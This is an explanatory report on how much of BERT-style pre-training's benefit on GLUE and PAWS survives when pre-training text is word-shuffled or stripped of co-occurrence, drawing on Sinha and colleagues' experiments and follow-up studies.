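# Do the benefits of BERT-style pre-training survive shuffled word order and non-linguistic training tasks?

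## Masked-word pre-training, GLUE and how to measure a surviving gain

Google researchers released BERT, a neural network for processing English text, in 2018. In pre-training, the network reads a large body of unlabelled text and learns to fill in hidden words. In fine-tuning, it trains further on labelled examples of one task, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. This method beat earlier systems on a wide range of language tasks, and later models adopted it, including RoBERTa, a 2019 model from Facebook that uses the same design and more data.

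It is less clear why the first stage helps. From 2020 on, several groups studied this by damaging pre-training and measuring the effect on task scores. They shuffled the words of the text, replaced the hidden-word task with labels that mean nothing to a person, used data with no language in it, or cut the link between words and their learned vectors. Scores often fell much less than expected. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (Sinha, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shuffled the words within every sentence of the pre-training text, and accuracy dropped by 3.3 points on average. Whether that drop is large depends on what the tasks require and how many points pre-training had added.

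### Pre-training and fine-tuning

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pre-trained their network on 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia. The smaller version, BERT-base, has 12 layers and 110 million weights, and its pre-training took four days on 16 specialised chips. Fine-tuning takes a separate copy of the pre-trained network for each task, adds one small output layer, and adjusts all the weights on the task's own examples. This takes at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU. The natural comparison is random initialisation, where the same network is fine-tuned in the same way but starts from random weights instead of pre-trained ones.

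The network processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and splits rarer words into pieces, so "flightless" becomes "flight" and "less".

The pre-training task is masked language modelling (MLM), which Devlin and colleagues illustrate with the sentence "my dog is hairy". The training program picks 15% of tokens at random. If it picks "hairy", it replaces the word with a blank symbol 80% of the time, replaces it with a random word ("my dog is apple") 10% of the time, and leaves it unchanged the remaining 10%. In each case the network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of "hairy". The two 10% cases are included because the blank symbol never occurs in fine-tuning. Since any visible word might be wrong, the network has to maintain a usable representation of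 every word. BERT also had a second pre-training task, judging whether one passage follows another, but the later experiments mostly examine MLM.

Each token enters the network as a vector called its word embedding. These vectors are the rows of the embedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. In BERT-base each row holds 768 numbers, and the matrix contains about 23 million weights, a fifth of the model. BERT adds two vectors to each word embedding. One marks which of two input passages the token belongs to, and the other, the position embedding, marks the token's place in the sequence. Pre-training adjusts all of these vectors together with the layers above them.

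### Why an encoder needs position embeddings

BERT gets information about word order only from the position embedding. BERT is a transformer encoder, a stack of layers in which every token draws information from all the others, both left and right. If $X$ is the matrix of token vectors, with one row per token, a layer first computes a score for every pair of tokens, $A = XW_q(XW_k)^{\top}/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors and the $W$ matrices hold learned weights. It then turns each row of scores into proportions that sum to one and uses them to mix the tokens' vectors: $M = \mathrm{softmax}(A)\,XW_v$.

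This computation does not use token positions. Dufter, Schmitt and Schütze (2021), in *Position Information in Transformers*, give a short proof that reordering the input only reorders the output. If a permutation matrix $P$ reorders the rows of $X$, the scores become $PAP^{\top}$ and the output becomes $P\,\mathrm{softmax}(A)\,P^{\top}P\,XW_v$. Since $P^{\top}P$ is the identity matrix, the result is $PM$, the same vectors in a different order. The rest of the layer treats each token separately, so the property holds through every layer; *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) states it as a theorem for networks of any depth. An encoder without position embeddings therefore treats a sentence as a bag of words. It computes the same vector for "dog" in "the cat chases the dog" and "the dog chases the cat", so it cannot tell who is chasing whom.

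Masked language models predict words much less accurately when trained without position embeddings. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained masked models of RoBERTa's larger design with and without them and compared perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words left as candidates for each prediction. Perplexity was 4.06 with position embeddings and 147.18 without. The difference was tiny for models that read strictly from left to right, such as the GPT series. A left-to-right model with 1.3 billion weights had a perplexity of 13.05 with position embeddings and 13.10 without. Haviv and colleagues conjecture that, because each token in these models has access only to earlier tokens, the model can in effect count them. Findings about word order in BERT therefore do not automatically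 carry over to left-to-right models.

### The tasks in GLUE, and PAWS

Most of the experiments use GLUE to measure the benefit of pre-training. GLUE is a benchmark of nine English tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing datasets. The table lists the eight tasks that matter here, plus PAWS, a separate dataset that researchers often run alongside GLUE. The table's last column gives the score of a system that guesses or always gives the more common answer.

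| Task | What the model must decide | Training examples | Metric | Score without reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this sentence grammatical English? | 8,500 | Matthews correlation | 0 |
| SST-2 | Is this sentence from a film review positive or negative? | 67,000 | accuracy | about 50 |
| MRPC | Do two sentences from the news mean the same? | 3,700 | accuracy and F1 | 68 (accuracy) |
| QQP | Do two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing? | 364,000 | accuracy and F1 | 63 (accuracy) |
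| STS-B | How similar are two sentences, on a scale from 1 to 5? | 7,000 | correlation with human ratings | 0 |
| MNLI | Does the first sentence imply the second, contradict it, or neither? | 393,000 | accuracy | about 33 |
| QNLI | Does this sentence contain the answer to this question? | 105,000 | accuracy | about 50 |
| RTE | Does the first text imply the second? | 2,500 | accuracy | about 50 |
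| PAWS (Wikipedia part) | Do two sentences made of nearly the same words mean the same? | 49,000 | accuracy | about 56 |

Matthews correlation runs from −1 to 1, and papers usually multiply it by 100. F1 combines the share of pairs marked as paraphrases that really are paraphrases with the share of real paraphrases that the model finds. The ninth task, WNLI, tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. It has only 634 training examples, and none of the systems that Wang and colleagues tried did better on it than giving the same answer every time. Devlin and colleagues left it out of their average.

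GLUE tasks vary widely in how much they depend on word order. One baseline in the GLUE paper averages pretrained word vectors for each sentence and trains a small classifier on the average, so it ignores word order. It scored 80.0 on SST-2 and 72.1 on QNLI, but 0.0 on CoLA. BERT-base later scored 93.5, 90.5 and 52.1 on the same tasks. A model can therefore get a high GLUE average while capturing sentence structure only crudely, because words such as "thrilling" or "dull" are strong clues to a film review's sentiment, and shared vocabulary helps a lot in matching questions to answers.

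*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) introduced a dataset designed to close this loophole. It contains pairs such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", which use the same words but differ in meaning. Such pairs are rare in QQP, where only about 1,000 of some 400,000 pairs have identical words, and four fifths of those are true paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues generated many more by swapping words within sentences and by translating sentences into German and back, then had people judge whether each pair was a paraphrase. BERT fine-tuned on QQP alone got 33.5% of the Quora-based pairs right, which is worse than calling none of them a paraphrase. Adding 12,000 such pairs to its training data raised its accuracy to 85.0%. After training on the larger Wikipedia part, which the shuffling experiments use, BERT scored 90.4%, while a bag-of-words model scored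 55.8%, the same as always answering "no".

So PAWS does require sensitivity to word order, but that sensitivity doesn't necessarily have to come from pre-training. Zhang and colleagues also tested DIIN, a network of 590,000 weights with no pre-training beyond fixed word vectors, and it reached 88.6% on the Wikipedia part. Nearly 50,000 labelled pairs seem to be enough to teach a suitable network most of the order sensitivity the task requires.

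### GLUE and BERT-type encoders today

GLUE has long since stopped testing the limits of language technology. RoBERTa passed the benchmark's human baseline in July 2019, and Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) counted 13 more methods above it in *Out of Order*. Researchers now use GLUE as a routine benchmark for encoders and as a convenient testbed. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) reports results for each GLUE task, with an average of 86.0 for an encoder of only 31 million weights, and *CrossMean* (2026) tests a model-merging method on copies of BERT-base fine-tuned on GLUE.

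Encoders are still in everyday use, although left-to-right models now dominate the field. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), they suit tasks in which the input is bounded and the output is a label, a span of text or a retrieval score. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) lists as uses search over large collections, filtering of training data for other models, and reward modelling, where a model scores another model's outputs during that model's training. Its best encoder averages 91.0 on GLUE, against 84.7 for BERT-base in the same comparison.

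In their experiments, GLUE scores stopped rising after one to two trillion tokens of pre-training, while the network kept getting better at predicting hidden words. So even with undamaged text, a model can improve at the pre-training task without improving after fine-tuning. They also found no special advantage in hiding 15% of the tokens, as BERT does. A 150-million-weight encoder averaged 89.5 on GLUE with 6% hidden and 87.5 with 50% hidden, though it did better at retrieval with 50%.

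GLUE averages from different papers are hard to compare, so altered and unaltered pre-training can be compared safely only within a single study. BERT-base averages 84.7 in Park and colleagues' table and 79.6 in the original table by Devlin and colleagues, which uses results from GLUE's test server and scores the two paraphrase tasks by F1. The choice of metric alone matters. On QQP, BERT-base has an F1 of 71.2 in the original paper and an accuracy of 90.5 in the PAWS paper. Averages drop further if the network stays frozen and only a small classifier on top of it learns the task. *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders* (2026) tests models this way, and the best model in one of its comparisons, with 279 million weights, averages 73.8.

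### Two explanations of BERT's success

Before neural networks became standard, language software worked as a pipeline. One program labelled the parts of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and others identified who did what to whom and which expressions referred to the same thing. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, found traces of the same sequence inside BERT. They froze the pre-trained network and, for eight such labelling tasks, trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a linguistic property from the network's internal vectors. Information about parts of speech became available in the lowest layers, followed by phrase structure, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference.

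Individual sentences did not always follow the sequence. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a city. In higher layers, after the network had represented Toronto as the object of "smoked", they labelled it as an organisation, the sports team.

On this account, pre-training helps because it teaches the network grammar and some semantics, which fine-tuning then uses. The evidence that fine-tuning uses this knowledge is thin, and Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that finding a pattern with a probe does not show how the network uses it. Much apparent grammar is also available without context. In their data, 89% of part-of-speech labels were already correct at layer zero, from the word embeddings alone.

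The rival explanation starts from the linguist Zellig Harris's 1954 proposal that words with similar meanings occur in similar surroundings, now known as the distributional hypothesis. Word2vec, a method from 2013, turned this idea into a training procedure that learns a vector for each word, so that the vectors predict which words appear near which others. In its basic form, the probability of finding a word $t$ near a word $w$ depends only on the product of their two vectors, and the order of the nearby words has no effect. Such a method learns co-occurrence statistics (information about which words appear together).

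Sinha and colleagues argue that BERT is closer to this tradition than it looks, and derive it from word2vec in four steps. The first is to split words into pieces to keep the vocabulary manageable. The second is to replace word2vec's small window with the whole sentence, minus the hidden word. The third is to replace the simple product of two vectors with a stack of attention layers that takes in all the context at once. The fourth is to add data and computing power. The third step lets the network learn which combinations of words predict another word, whereas word2vec learns only from pairs. Sinha and colleagues hold that these richer co-occurrence statistics explain most of BERT's success.

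Shuffling roughly separates the two accounts. English marks much of its grammar by word order, so a network that reads only scrambled sentences has little chance to learn a pipeline, but it still sees which words share a sentence. Shuffled pre-training should therefore lose nearly all its benefit if grammar is what matters, and keep most of it if co-occurrence is. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a small drop may also mean that the tasks demand little grammar, or that fine-tuning on ordinary sentences teaches the grammar that pre-training missed.

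### The share of gain retained

To say how much of a benefit survives, one has to know how large it was. Call the model pre-trained on ordinary text the natural model, and the one with damaged pre-training the altered model. The share of gain retained is

share = (altered model − floor) / (natural model − floor),

where the floor is normally the score after fine-tuning from random initialisation.

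The same drop in score can remove very different shares of the gain from pre-training. In an invented example with two tasks, the natural model scores 90 and the altered model 85 on both. Random initialisation scores 80 on the first task, so pre-training added 10 points and the altered model keeps 5 of them, or 50%. On the second task, random initialisation scores 40, so pre-training added 50 points and the altered model keeps 45, or 90%.

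Real tasks differ in this way. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, a RoBERTa model with ordinary pre-training scored 91.3 on QQP and a randomly initialised one scored 81.5, a benefit of less than 10 points. On QNLI the scores were 92.5 and 62.2, a benefit of about 30 points. The QQP scores also show why chance is usually the wrong baseline. Always answering "no" scores about 63%, and fine-tuning on 364,000 examples without pre-training closes most of the gap between that and the pre-trained score. Measuring from 63 would therefore count gains from fine-tuning as benefits of pre-training.

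Other measures in this literature do start from chance, including Pham and colleagues' score for sensitivity to word order. Sinha and colleagues define a "relative difference" as the share of the above-chance score that is lost. However, their published figures fit a floor of 0.5 points instead of the 50 needed for two-class tasks, apparently because of a slip between fractions and percentages. For RTE, where shuffling lowered the score from 73.6 to 68.5, they report a loss of 7%. The loss is 22% with a floor of 50. With their random-initialisation score of 53.0 as the floor, it is 25%, so 75% of the gain over random initialisation is retained.

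The share becomes unstable when the benefit is small. If the natural model scores 90 and the floor is 88, one point of noise moves the share by 50 percentage points. Noise of that size is common on the small tasks; the scores of Sinha and colleagues' natural model varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points on RTE and 21 on CoLA. The average share also depends on how it is calculated. For the two invented tasks, the mean of the shares is 70%, but the share computed from the mean scores is 83%, because the second method gives more weight to the task on which pre-training helped most.

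## Pre-training on text with shuffled word order

Sinha and colleagues pre-trained nine versions of one network and fine-tuned them all on the same tasks. One learned from ordinary text. The other eight learned without some of the information in that text, ranging from the order of words in a sentence to any information about which words appear together. A tenth version, which was not pre-trained, serves as the lower baseline.

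### The network and its training

The network is RoBERTa-base, which has 12 layers and 125 million weights. The training recipe comes from *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019), a replication of BERT which found that the original was trained far too little. Each version was trained on 16 gigabytes of books and English Wikipedia, or on an altered copy of that text. Training ran for 100,000 updates of about 8,000 sequences each and took up to three days on 64 GPUs. Each main version was trained three times with different random seeds. The public RoBERTa had ten times as much text and five times as many updates, so even the model trained on unaltered text in this experiment is weaker than the public one.

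For fine-tuning, Sinha and colleagues tried six combinations of learning rate and batch size for each version, then ran the best one with five random seeds and averaged the scores. The damaged models were therefore not limited to settings that suit the natural model. The sentences used in fine-tuning and testing were in normal order, except in a separate experiment that shuffled them too.

### One sentence, shuffled four ways

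The corpus contains an eleven-word sentence about *Datura*, a genus of plants. The table shows four shuffled versions of it from the paper, with slashes added between the units that the program moved.

| Units kept whole | Text |
|---|---|
| original | All species of "Datura" are poisonous, especially their seeds and flowers. |
| single words | seeds / and / species / of / poisonous, / "Datura" / their / are / All / flowers. / especially |
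| runs of 2 words | "Datura" are / especially their / flowers. / seeds and / of / All species / poisonous, |
| runs of 3 words | especially their seeds / flowers. / "Datura" are poisonous, / All species of / and |
| runs of 4 words | flowers. / poisonous, / species of "Datura" are / All / especially their seeds and |

To shuffle single words, the program draws random orders until it finds one that leaves no word in its original place. An eleven-word sentence has about 14.7 million such orders, but the corpus contains only one for each sentence, which keeps it the same size as the original.

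To keep longer runs of words (n-grams) whole, the program first picks a random starting point and joins the next *n* words into one unit. It repeats this until no *n* adjacent words remain unjoined, then shuffles the units and the leftover words by the same rule. In the four-word case, it joined "species of 'Datura' are" and "especially their seeds and", which left three words unjoined.

All four versions keep the same eleven words together, so they preserve all the information about which words share a sentence. A little of the original order also survives. The words in "seeds and" and "species of" are still next to each other after the single-word shuffle, and the pieces of longer words stay in sequence because the program moves whole words. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) examines this last leak of order information.

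### What the other versions remove

The word-shuffled model was still trained on sentences in their natural order. For a harsher test, Sinha and colleagues joined neighbouring sentences into blocks of up to 512 tokens, the usual maximum input for BERT and RoBERTa, and shuffled the words across each block. A network trained on this text can learn that "poisonous" and "flowers" tend to occur in the same passage, but not that they tend to occur in the same sentence.

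Another version removes co-occurrence, except within names. Its corpus is the same size as the original but consists of words drawn at random according to their frequency. "Poisonous" appears about as often as before, but can appear next to any word. Names are treated as single units, so the words of a name like "New York" still appear together. A variant draws all words equally often, which removes word frequency too.

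The version without position embeddings trains on ordinary sentences, but the network cannot tell what order the words are in. Sinha and colleagues also fine-tuned it without position embeddings, so unlike the other versions, it cannot learn about word order from the fine-tuning tasks.

### Scores on GLUE and PAWS

The table gives accuracy for every task except CoLA, which is scored by Matthews correlation times 100. MNLI has two test sets, and the figures are for the one whose texts come from the same kinds of sources as the training examples.

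| Pre-training | QNLI | RTE | QQP | SST-2 | MRPC | PAWS | MNLI | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text | 92.5 | 73.6 | 91.3 | 93.8 | 89.1 | 94.5 | 86.1 | 52.5 |
| Shuffled runs of 4 words | 91.7 | 70.9 | 91.4 | 92.5 | 86.9 | 94.3 | 83.8 | 35.3 |
| Shuffled runs of 3 words | 91.6 | 69.8 | 91.2 | 92.0 | 86.2 | 94.0 | 83.8 | 40.8 |
| Shuffled runs of 2 words | 90.5 | 70.0 | 91.3 | 91.8 | 85.9 | 93.5 | 83.5 | 50.8 |
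| Shuffled words | 89.1 | 68.5 | 91.0 | 90.4 | 86.1 | 89.7 | 82.6 | 31.1 |
| Words shuffled across 512 tokens | 85.0 | 56.1 | 90.2 | 86.1 | 79.4 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 12.5 |
| Natural text, no position embeddings | 77.6 | 54.8 | 87.8 | 83.2 | 72.8 | 57.2 | 63.4 | 2.4 |
| Random words, equal frequency | 77.7 | 53.8 | 85.9 | 84.0 | 71.4 | 58.4 | 72.1 | 8.9 |
| Random words, natural frequency | 66.9 | 53.7 | 85.6 | 83.2 | 70.6 | 58.6 | 71.9 | 0.9 |
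| None (random initialisation) | 62.2 | 53.0 | 81.5 | 82.0 | 70.3 | 56.6 | 65.7 | 8.1 |

Across the seven accuracy tasks, the model pre-trained on shuffled words averages 3.3 points lower than the model pre-trained on natural text. The gap ranges from 0.2 points on QQP to 5.1 on RTE. It is 4.8 points on PAWS, whose sentence pairs differ mainly in word order, but shrinks to 1.0 if the shuffling keeps pairs of adjacent words together. If it keeps runs of four words together, the model scores within 0.2 points of the natural-text model on PAWS and within 1.3 on average.

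Scores fall much faster once the shuffle crosses sentence boundaries. On RTE, the 512-token model scores only three points above a randomly initialised one, and its PAWS score has a standard deviation of almost 13 points across runs. Models trained without co-occurrence information, or without position embeddings, do hardly better on PAWS than one that always answers "no".

The CoLA scores are much less reliable than the others. The natural model scored 52.5 with a standard deviation of 21, and the model for runs of four words scored 35.3 with a standard deviation of 32. Three fine-tuning runs scoring about 59 and two scoring zero would produce almost exactly the four-word figures, and a model that gives the same answer to every question scores zero. So the low four-word average probably reflects fine-tuning runs that failed outright, and the successful ones may have come close to the natural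 model. The word-shuffled model's drop to 31.1, with a standard deviation of 10, looks more like a real loss, but a second word-shuffled model, for which Sinha and colleagues varied the random seed of the shuffle, scored 50.1.

### How much of the gain survives

Sinha and colleagues do not report the share of gain retained over random initialisation, but it follows from their scores. On QNLI, ordinary pre-training raised accuracy from 62.17 to 92.45, a gain of 30.28 points. The word-shuffled model reached 89.05, which is 26.88 points above the floor. Its share is

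(89.05 − 62.17) / (92.45 − 62.17) = 26.88 / 30.28 = 89%.

The next table does the same for the average of the seven accuracy tasks, leaving out CoLA because of its noise.

| Pre-training | Average accuracy | Share of gain retained |
|---|---|---|
| Natural text | 88.7 | 100% |
| Shuffled runs of 4 words | 87.3 | 94% |
| Shuffled runs of 3 words | 86.9 | 92% |
| Shuffled runs of 2 words | 86.6 | 90% |
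| Shuffled words | 85.3 | 84% |
| Words shuffled across 512 tokens | 78.8 | 54% |
| Random words, equal frequency | 71.9 | 21% |
| Natural text, no position embeddings | 71.0 | 17% |
| Random words, natural frequency | 70.1 | 13% |
| None (random initialisation) | 67.3 | 0% |

Averaging the seven separate shares instead changes no figure by more than three percentage points.

The share of the pre-training gain that the word-shuffled model keeps on each task does not match how much the task seems to depend on word order. The model keeps 87% of the gain on PAWS but only 72% on SST-2, a film-review task on which even a bag-of-words system does well. The loss on SST-2 is only 3.3 points, but pre-training had added only 11.8. The model keeps the most on QQP, at 98%, and between 75% and 84% on RTE, MNLI and MRPC. The high share on PAWS is less surprising because other networks, with no pre-training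 beyond word vectors, also learn most of that task from its 49,000 labelled examples.

The averages suggest a rough breakdown of the gain from pre-training. Random words in their natural frequencies retain 13% of it. Text that preserves which words share a passage retains 54%, and text that preserves which words share a sentence retains 84%. Natural word order accounts for the last 16 points. The step from 54% to 84% involves more than co-occurrence, because when words are shuffled only within their sentence, words from the same sentence stay near each other, and a network can learn to attend to nearby positions. Shuffling across 512 tokens removes this information.

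Word frequency seems to contribute nothing. The model trained on equally frequent words has a higher share than the natural-frequency model, 21% against 13%, but nearly all of that difference comes from QNLI, where the natural-frequency model's scores had a standard deviation of 9 points.

Sinha and colleagues also infer that position embeddings are critical for learning even when the word order is unnatural. The word-shuffled model beats the version without position embeddings by a wide margin, and so does the 512-token model, which has the same co-occurrence information as that version. But the position-free network also lacks position embeddings during fine-tuning, so part of its deficit may arise there. On MNLI it scores below the randomly initialised network, which has position embeddings and 393,000 examples in normal word order to learn from.

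### From word2vec to BERT

The paper concludes that masked language models succeed mostly because they learn which words appear together, including in groups of three or more. An abstract on Meta's website uses the stronger phrase "almost entirely". "Mostly" fits the results better, since models pre-trained on shuffled text keep 84% of the average gain, and less than three quarters of the gain on SST-2.

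The four-step derivation of BERT from word2vec makes this conclusion less surprising. In word2vec, the probability of a word $t$ near a word $w$ is proportional to $e^{f(t,w)}$, where $f$ is the dot product of the two words' vectors. Training on this objective approximately records how much more often each pair of words appears together than chance would predict. Computing exact probabilities requires a sum over the whole vocabulary, which word2vec avoids in practice by comparing the true word with a few random ones. BERT can compute the sum because its vocabulary of word pieces is smaller.

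The most important step replaces $f(t,w)$ with $g(t,C(t))$, where $C(t)$ is the rest of the sentence and $g$ is the stack of attention layers. While $f$ scores one pair of words at a time, $g$ can depend on combinations of words. For example, "hot" and "dog" together make "mustard" likely, although neither word alone makes it much more likely.

The derivation shows that the two objectives belong to one family, but it does not show what the network learns. The formula does not restrict $g$ to co-occurrence. With position embeddings, $g$ can also use the order of the words in $C(t)$, and a network that worked out a sentence's grammar to guess the hidden word would fit the formula equally well. The evidence against that interpretation has to come from the shuffled models, whose training text contains very little word order to use.

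The word-shuffled model does much worse than the natural one at choosing the correct form of a verb. Sinha and colleagues use this result to answer the objection that the network might work out the natural order from the shuffled words and then learn grammar. If it had recovered the order, it should not do much worse. Even a network that did reconstruct sentences this way would find only the most likely order. From "dog", "man" and "bites", it would presumably conclude that the dog bites the man, even if the writer had said that the man bites the dog.

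A more serious difficulty is that the experiment shows what co-occurrence can provide, which may differ from what it does provide in ordinary pre-training. A model trained on natural text might learn some useful distinctions through grammar, while a model trained on shuffled text might learn the same distinctions another way. The 84% would then fairly measure how well a model can do without word order, but it would overstate how much of the natural model's advantage comes from co-occurrence. The model trained on random words also keeps 13% of the gain with almost no co-occurrence to learn from. If the contributions are additive, co-occurrence and any leaked order together account for about 71 of the 84 points.

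### Tests of the co-occurrence explanation

Chiang and Yogatama (2023) tested one specific version of the explanation in *The Distributional Hypothesis Does Not Fully Explain the Benefits*. If words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts, a masked language model could learn from those contexts which expressions are interchangeable. A network that already treats "tasty" and "delicious" as equivalent needs fewer labelled reviews, because it can classify a review containing "tasty" even if only "delicious" appeared in the fine-tuning data.

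They built an artificial language in which every meaning has two words, A and B, and generated sentences from two random processes. In one corpus, either word could appear wherever its meaning did, so synonyms appeared in the same contexts. In the other, the first process always used the A words and the second always used the B words, which hid the fact that the words were synonyms. They pre-trained one network on each corpus and fine-tuned both to recognise whether certain meanings occurred in a certain order.

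The network that could learn the synonyms needed fewer examples when the fine-tuning data mixed A sentences from one process with B sentences from the other. It could also handle B words after fine-tuning on A words alone, although this ability faded with more fine-tuning. When the words stayed the same but the test sentences came from the other process, both pre-trained networks beat a network trained from scratch, and the one that could learn the synonyms did no better than the other. Some of the benefit of pre-training therefore did not depend on synonyms.

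As a check on real language, Chiang and Yogatama fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 and MNLI. They replaced words, phrases or sentences in the test examples with synonyms or paraphrases and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They also had the original pre-trained BERT fill in a blank beside each original expression and its replacement, and measured how much the results differed. If the fine-tuned model relied on knowledge of synonyms from pre-training, its predictions should have changed most where the pre-trained model treated the two expressions as different. The correlation between the two measures was below 0.15 on both tasks.

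This counts against the idea that pre-trained models generalise mainly by knowing synonyms. It is weaker evidence against Sinha and colleagues' explanation, because that explanation covers any pattern of word co-occurrence and their test sentences came mostly from the same sources as the fine-tuning data. Chiang and Yogatama note that their own study left out other relations between words, and that testing with a single blank may miss part of what the model has learned about an expression.

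Zhao, Ravishankar and colleagues (2024), in *Word Order and World Knowledge*, tested the released shuffled models on 4,815 analogies of the form "Beijing is to China as Washington is to the United States". The shuffled models scored about as well as the natural one, while the model without position embeddings did far worse. The model trained on randomly drawn words also came close to the natural one, although it had almost no opportunity to learn which capital goes with which country, so these scores are weak evidence that the GLUE results extend to factual knowledge. Oddly, a RoBERTa-type model that Zhao and colleagues trained on just two million short extracts from Wikipedia scored 30.1, while the public RoBERTa scored 21.2. High scores on these analogies are therefore poor evidence for any account of what pre-training teaches.

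Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, scrambled letters instead of words. They trained small BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia text in which they had put the inner letters of each word, or all its letters, into alphabetical order. "Embedding" becomes "ebddeimng" in the milder version. They report a smaller drop on GLUE than they had expected. It helps explain this that sorting the letters in effect renames each word, and loses information only when two words get the same name, as "form" and "from" do. In a large corpus of British English, this affected 0.12% of distinct words when the first and last letters stayed in place, and 1.27% when all the letters were sorted. Given the rest of the sentence, an ordinary BERT picked the right word from such a group about 97% of the time. Sorting thus preserves nearly all co-occurrence information, but it also preserves word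 order, so these results fit both explanations of BERT's success.

### Limits of the design

Every model except the one without position embeddings could learn about word order during fine-tuning. Sinha and colleagues therefore conclude that word order in pre-training matters little, provided that the labelled examples can teach whatever order the task needs. This conclusion does not extend to a user with only a few dozen examples, and the model pre-trained on normal word order has a clear advantage early in fine-tuning.

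The tasks are also all of one kind: assigning a single label to a sentence or a pair of sentences. Sinha and colleagues name two common uses that they did not test, marking the answer to a question within a text and labelling every word in a sentence. Both require the network to track individual words and their positions, so losing word order could reduce performance more on these tasks.

The comparison covers only one network size and one training budget. The budget may matter, because the benefit of natural word order seems to appear late in training. When Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned the natural model from intermediate stages of its pre-training, scores on all tasks rose steeply over the first 20 to 25 passes through the corpus, but on some tasks word order began to help only after 30 to 50 passes. The experiment doesn't show whether longer training on more text would widen the gap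 between the natural and shuffled models or let the shuffled models catch up.

All the text is English, which relies heavily on word order to show who did what to whom. Many other languages mark this with word endings, which stay intact when whole words are shuffled. Shuffled pre-training might therefore do even less damage in Finnish or Turkish than in English. *On the Interplay between Positional Encodings, Morphological Complexity, and Word Order Flexibility* (2025) warns against applying conclusions about English to languages of a different type.

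Two studies have altered word order in several languages, but neither repeats this experiment. Zhao and colleagues rearranged subjects, verbs and objects into fixed orders in short extracts from five languages, then tested the resulting models on analogies. Subject-verb-object order gave the best scores in English and French and the worst in Spanish, while natural order scored in the middle in every language. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) uses a single parameter to shift a multilingual corpus gradually from its original order, through random order, to complete reversal. Irregular order made the text harder to learn across languages, but the models tested read from left to right, and such models can pick up word order even without position embeddings.

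## Shuffling the fine-tuning and test data

A model pre-trained on shuffled text may still do well on a task because the task needs little word order, or because fine-tuning teaches the model the order it needs. Shuffling only the pre-training text cannot distinguish these explanations, so several groups have shuffled the fine-tuning examples, the test sentences, or both.

### One shuffled sentence at test time

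Pham and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a more compact relative of BERT) on ordinary GLUE data, then shuffled the words of one sentence in each test example. If the task had two inputs, the other one stayed intact. They used only examples that the model had classified correctly, with equal numbers from each class, so accuracy started at 100% and guessing would give 50%. Their word-order sensitivity score is the share of this range that shuffling removes:

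$$s = \frac{100 - p}{100 - 50},$$

where $p$ is the accuracy after shuffling. On QNLI $p$ was 89.4, so $s$ is 10.6/50, or 0.21. A score of 0 means that shuffling changes no predictions, and a score of 1 means that it reduces the model to chance. The table averages the three models. Its last column gives the accuracy after a milder change, swapping two nouns.

| Task | Accuracy after shuffling words | Sensitivity score | Accuracy after swapping two nouns |
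|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 50.7 | 0.99 | 71.8 |
| RTE | 75.7 | 0.49 | 85.9 |
| QQP | 83.2 | 0.34 | 86.9 |
| MRPC | 83.9 | 0.32 | 96.5 |
| SST-2 | 84.0 | 0.32 | 97.8 |
| QNLI | 89.4 | 0.21 | 94.3 |

On every task except CoLA, between 75% and 90% of the correct predictions stayed the same. The models remained about as confident as before. On STS-B, the correlation with human ratings fell only from 89.7 to 87.8.

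On CoLA, the models labelled most scrambled sentences "unacceptable", which is reasonable because a scrambled sentence is no longer grammatical. Their accuracy was about 50% because it was scored against the original labels, and half the original sentences were acceptable. Fine-tuned BERT-type models can therefore detect scrambled word order when the task requires it.

The noun swaps are in some ways more revealing, because they usually change a sentence's meaning while leaving it grammatical. One swap turned "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" into "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" In a QNLI example, the model correctly judged that a passage answered a question about how long Phillips managed the Apollo missions. It gave the same judgement when a swap changed the question to how long Apollo managed the Phillips missions.

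### Cues that survive shuffling

Pham and colleagues looked for the cues behind these predictions on the two least sensitive tasks. For SST-2 they used LIME, a method that hides random sets of words to estimate how much each word contributes to the prediction. They applied it to 523 film-review sentences that RoBERTa classified correctly in all five shuffled versions, then looked up each sentence's most influential word in a sentiment dictionary, which contained 300 of these words. The sentence was always positive when the dictionary listed the word as positive, and was negative in 94% of cases when the word was listed as negative.

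They conclude that a single word is enough to predict at least 60% of the SST-2 validation set. They directly observed a match in only about a third of that set, in sentences they had selected for surviving shuffling, so 60% is an extrapolation.

The evidence for QNLI is stronger because it comes from an intervention. RoBERTa-base has 144 attention heads, parallel units that set how much each token draws on every other. Pham and colleagues found 15 heads that link similar words in the question and the answer, such as "manage" and "managed", regardless of their position. Switching off these heads lowered accuracy from 100% to 75.5% on examples the model had answered correctly, while switching off 15 random heads lowered it only to 97.0%. Matching similar words requires no knowledge of word order, so a network could plausibly learn to do it from shuffled text too.

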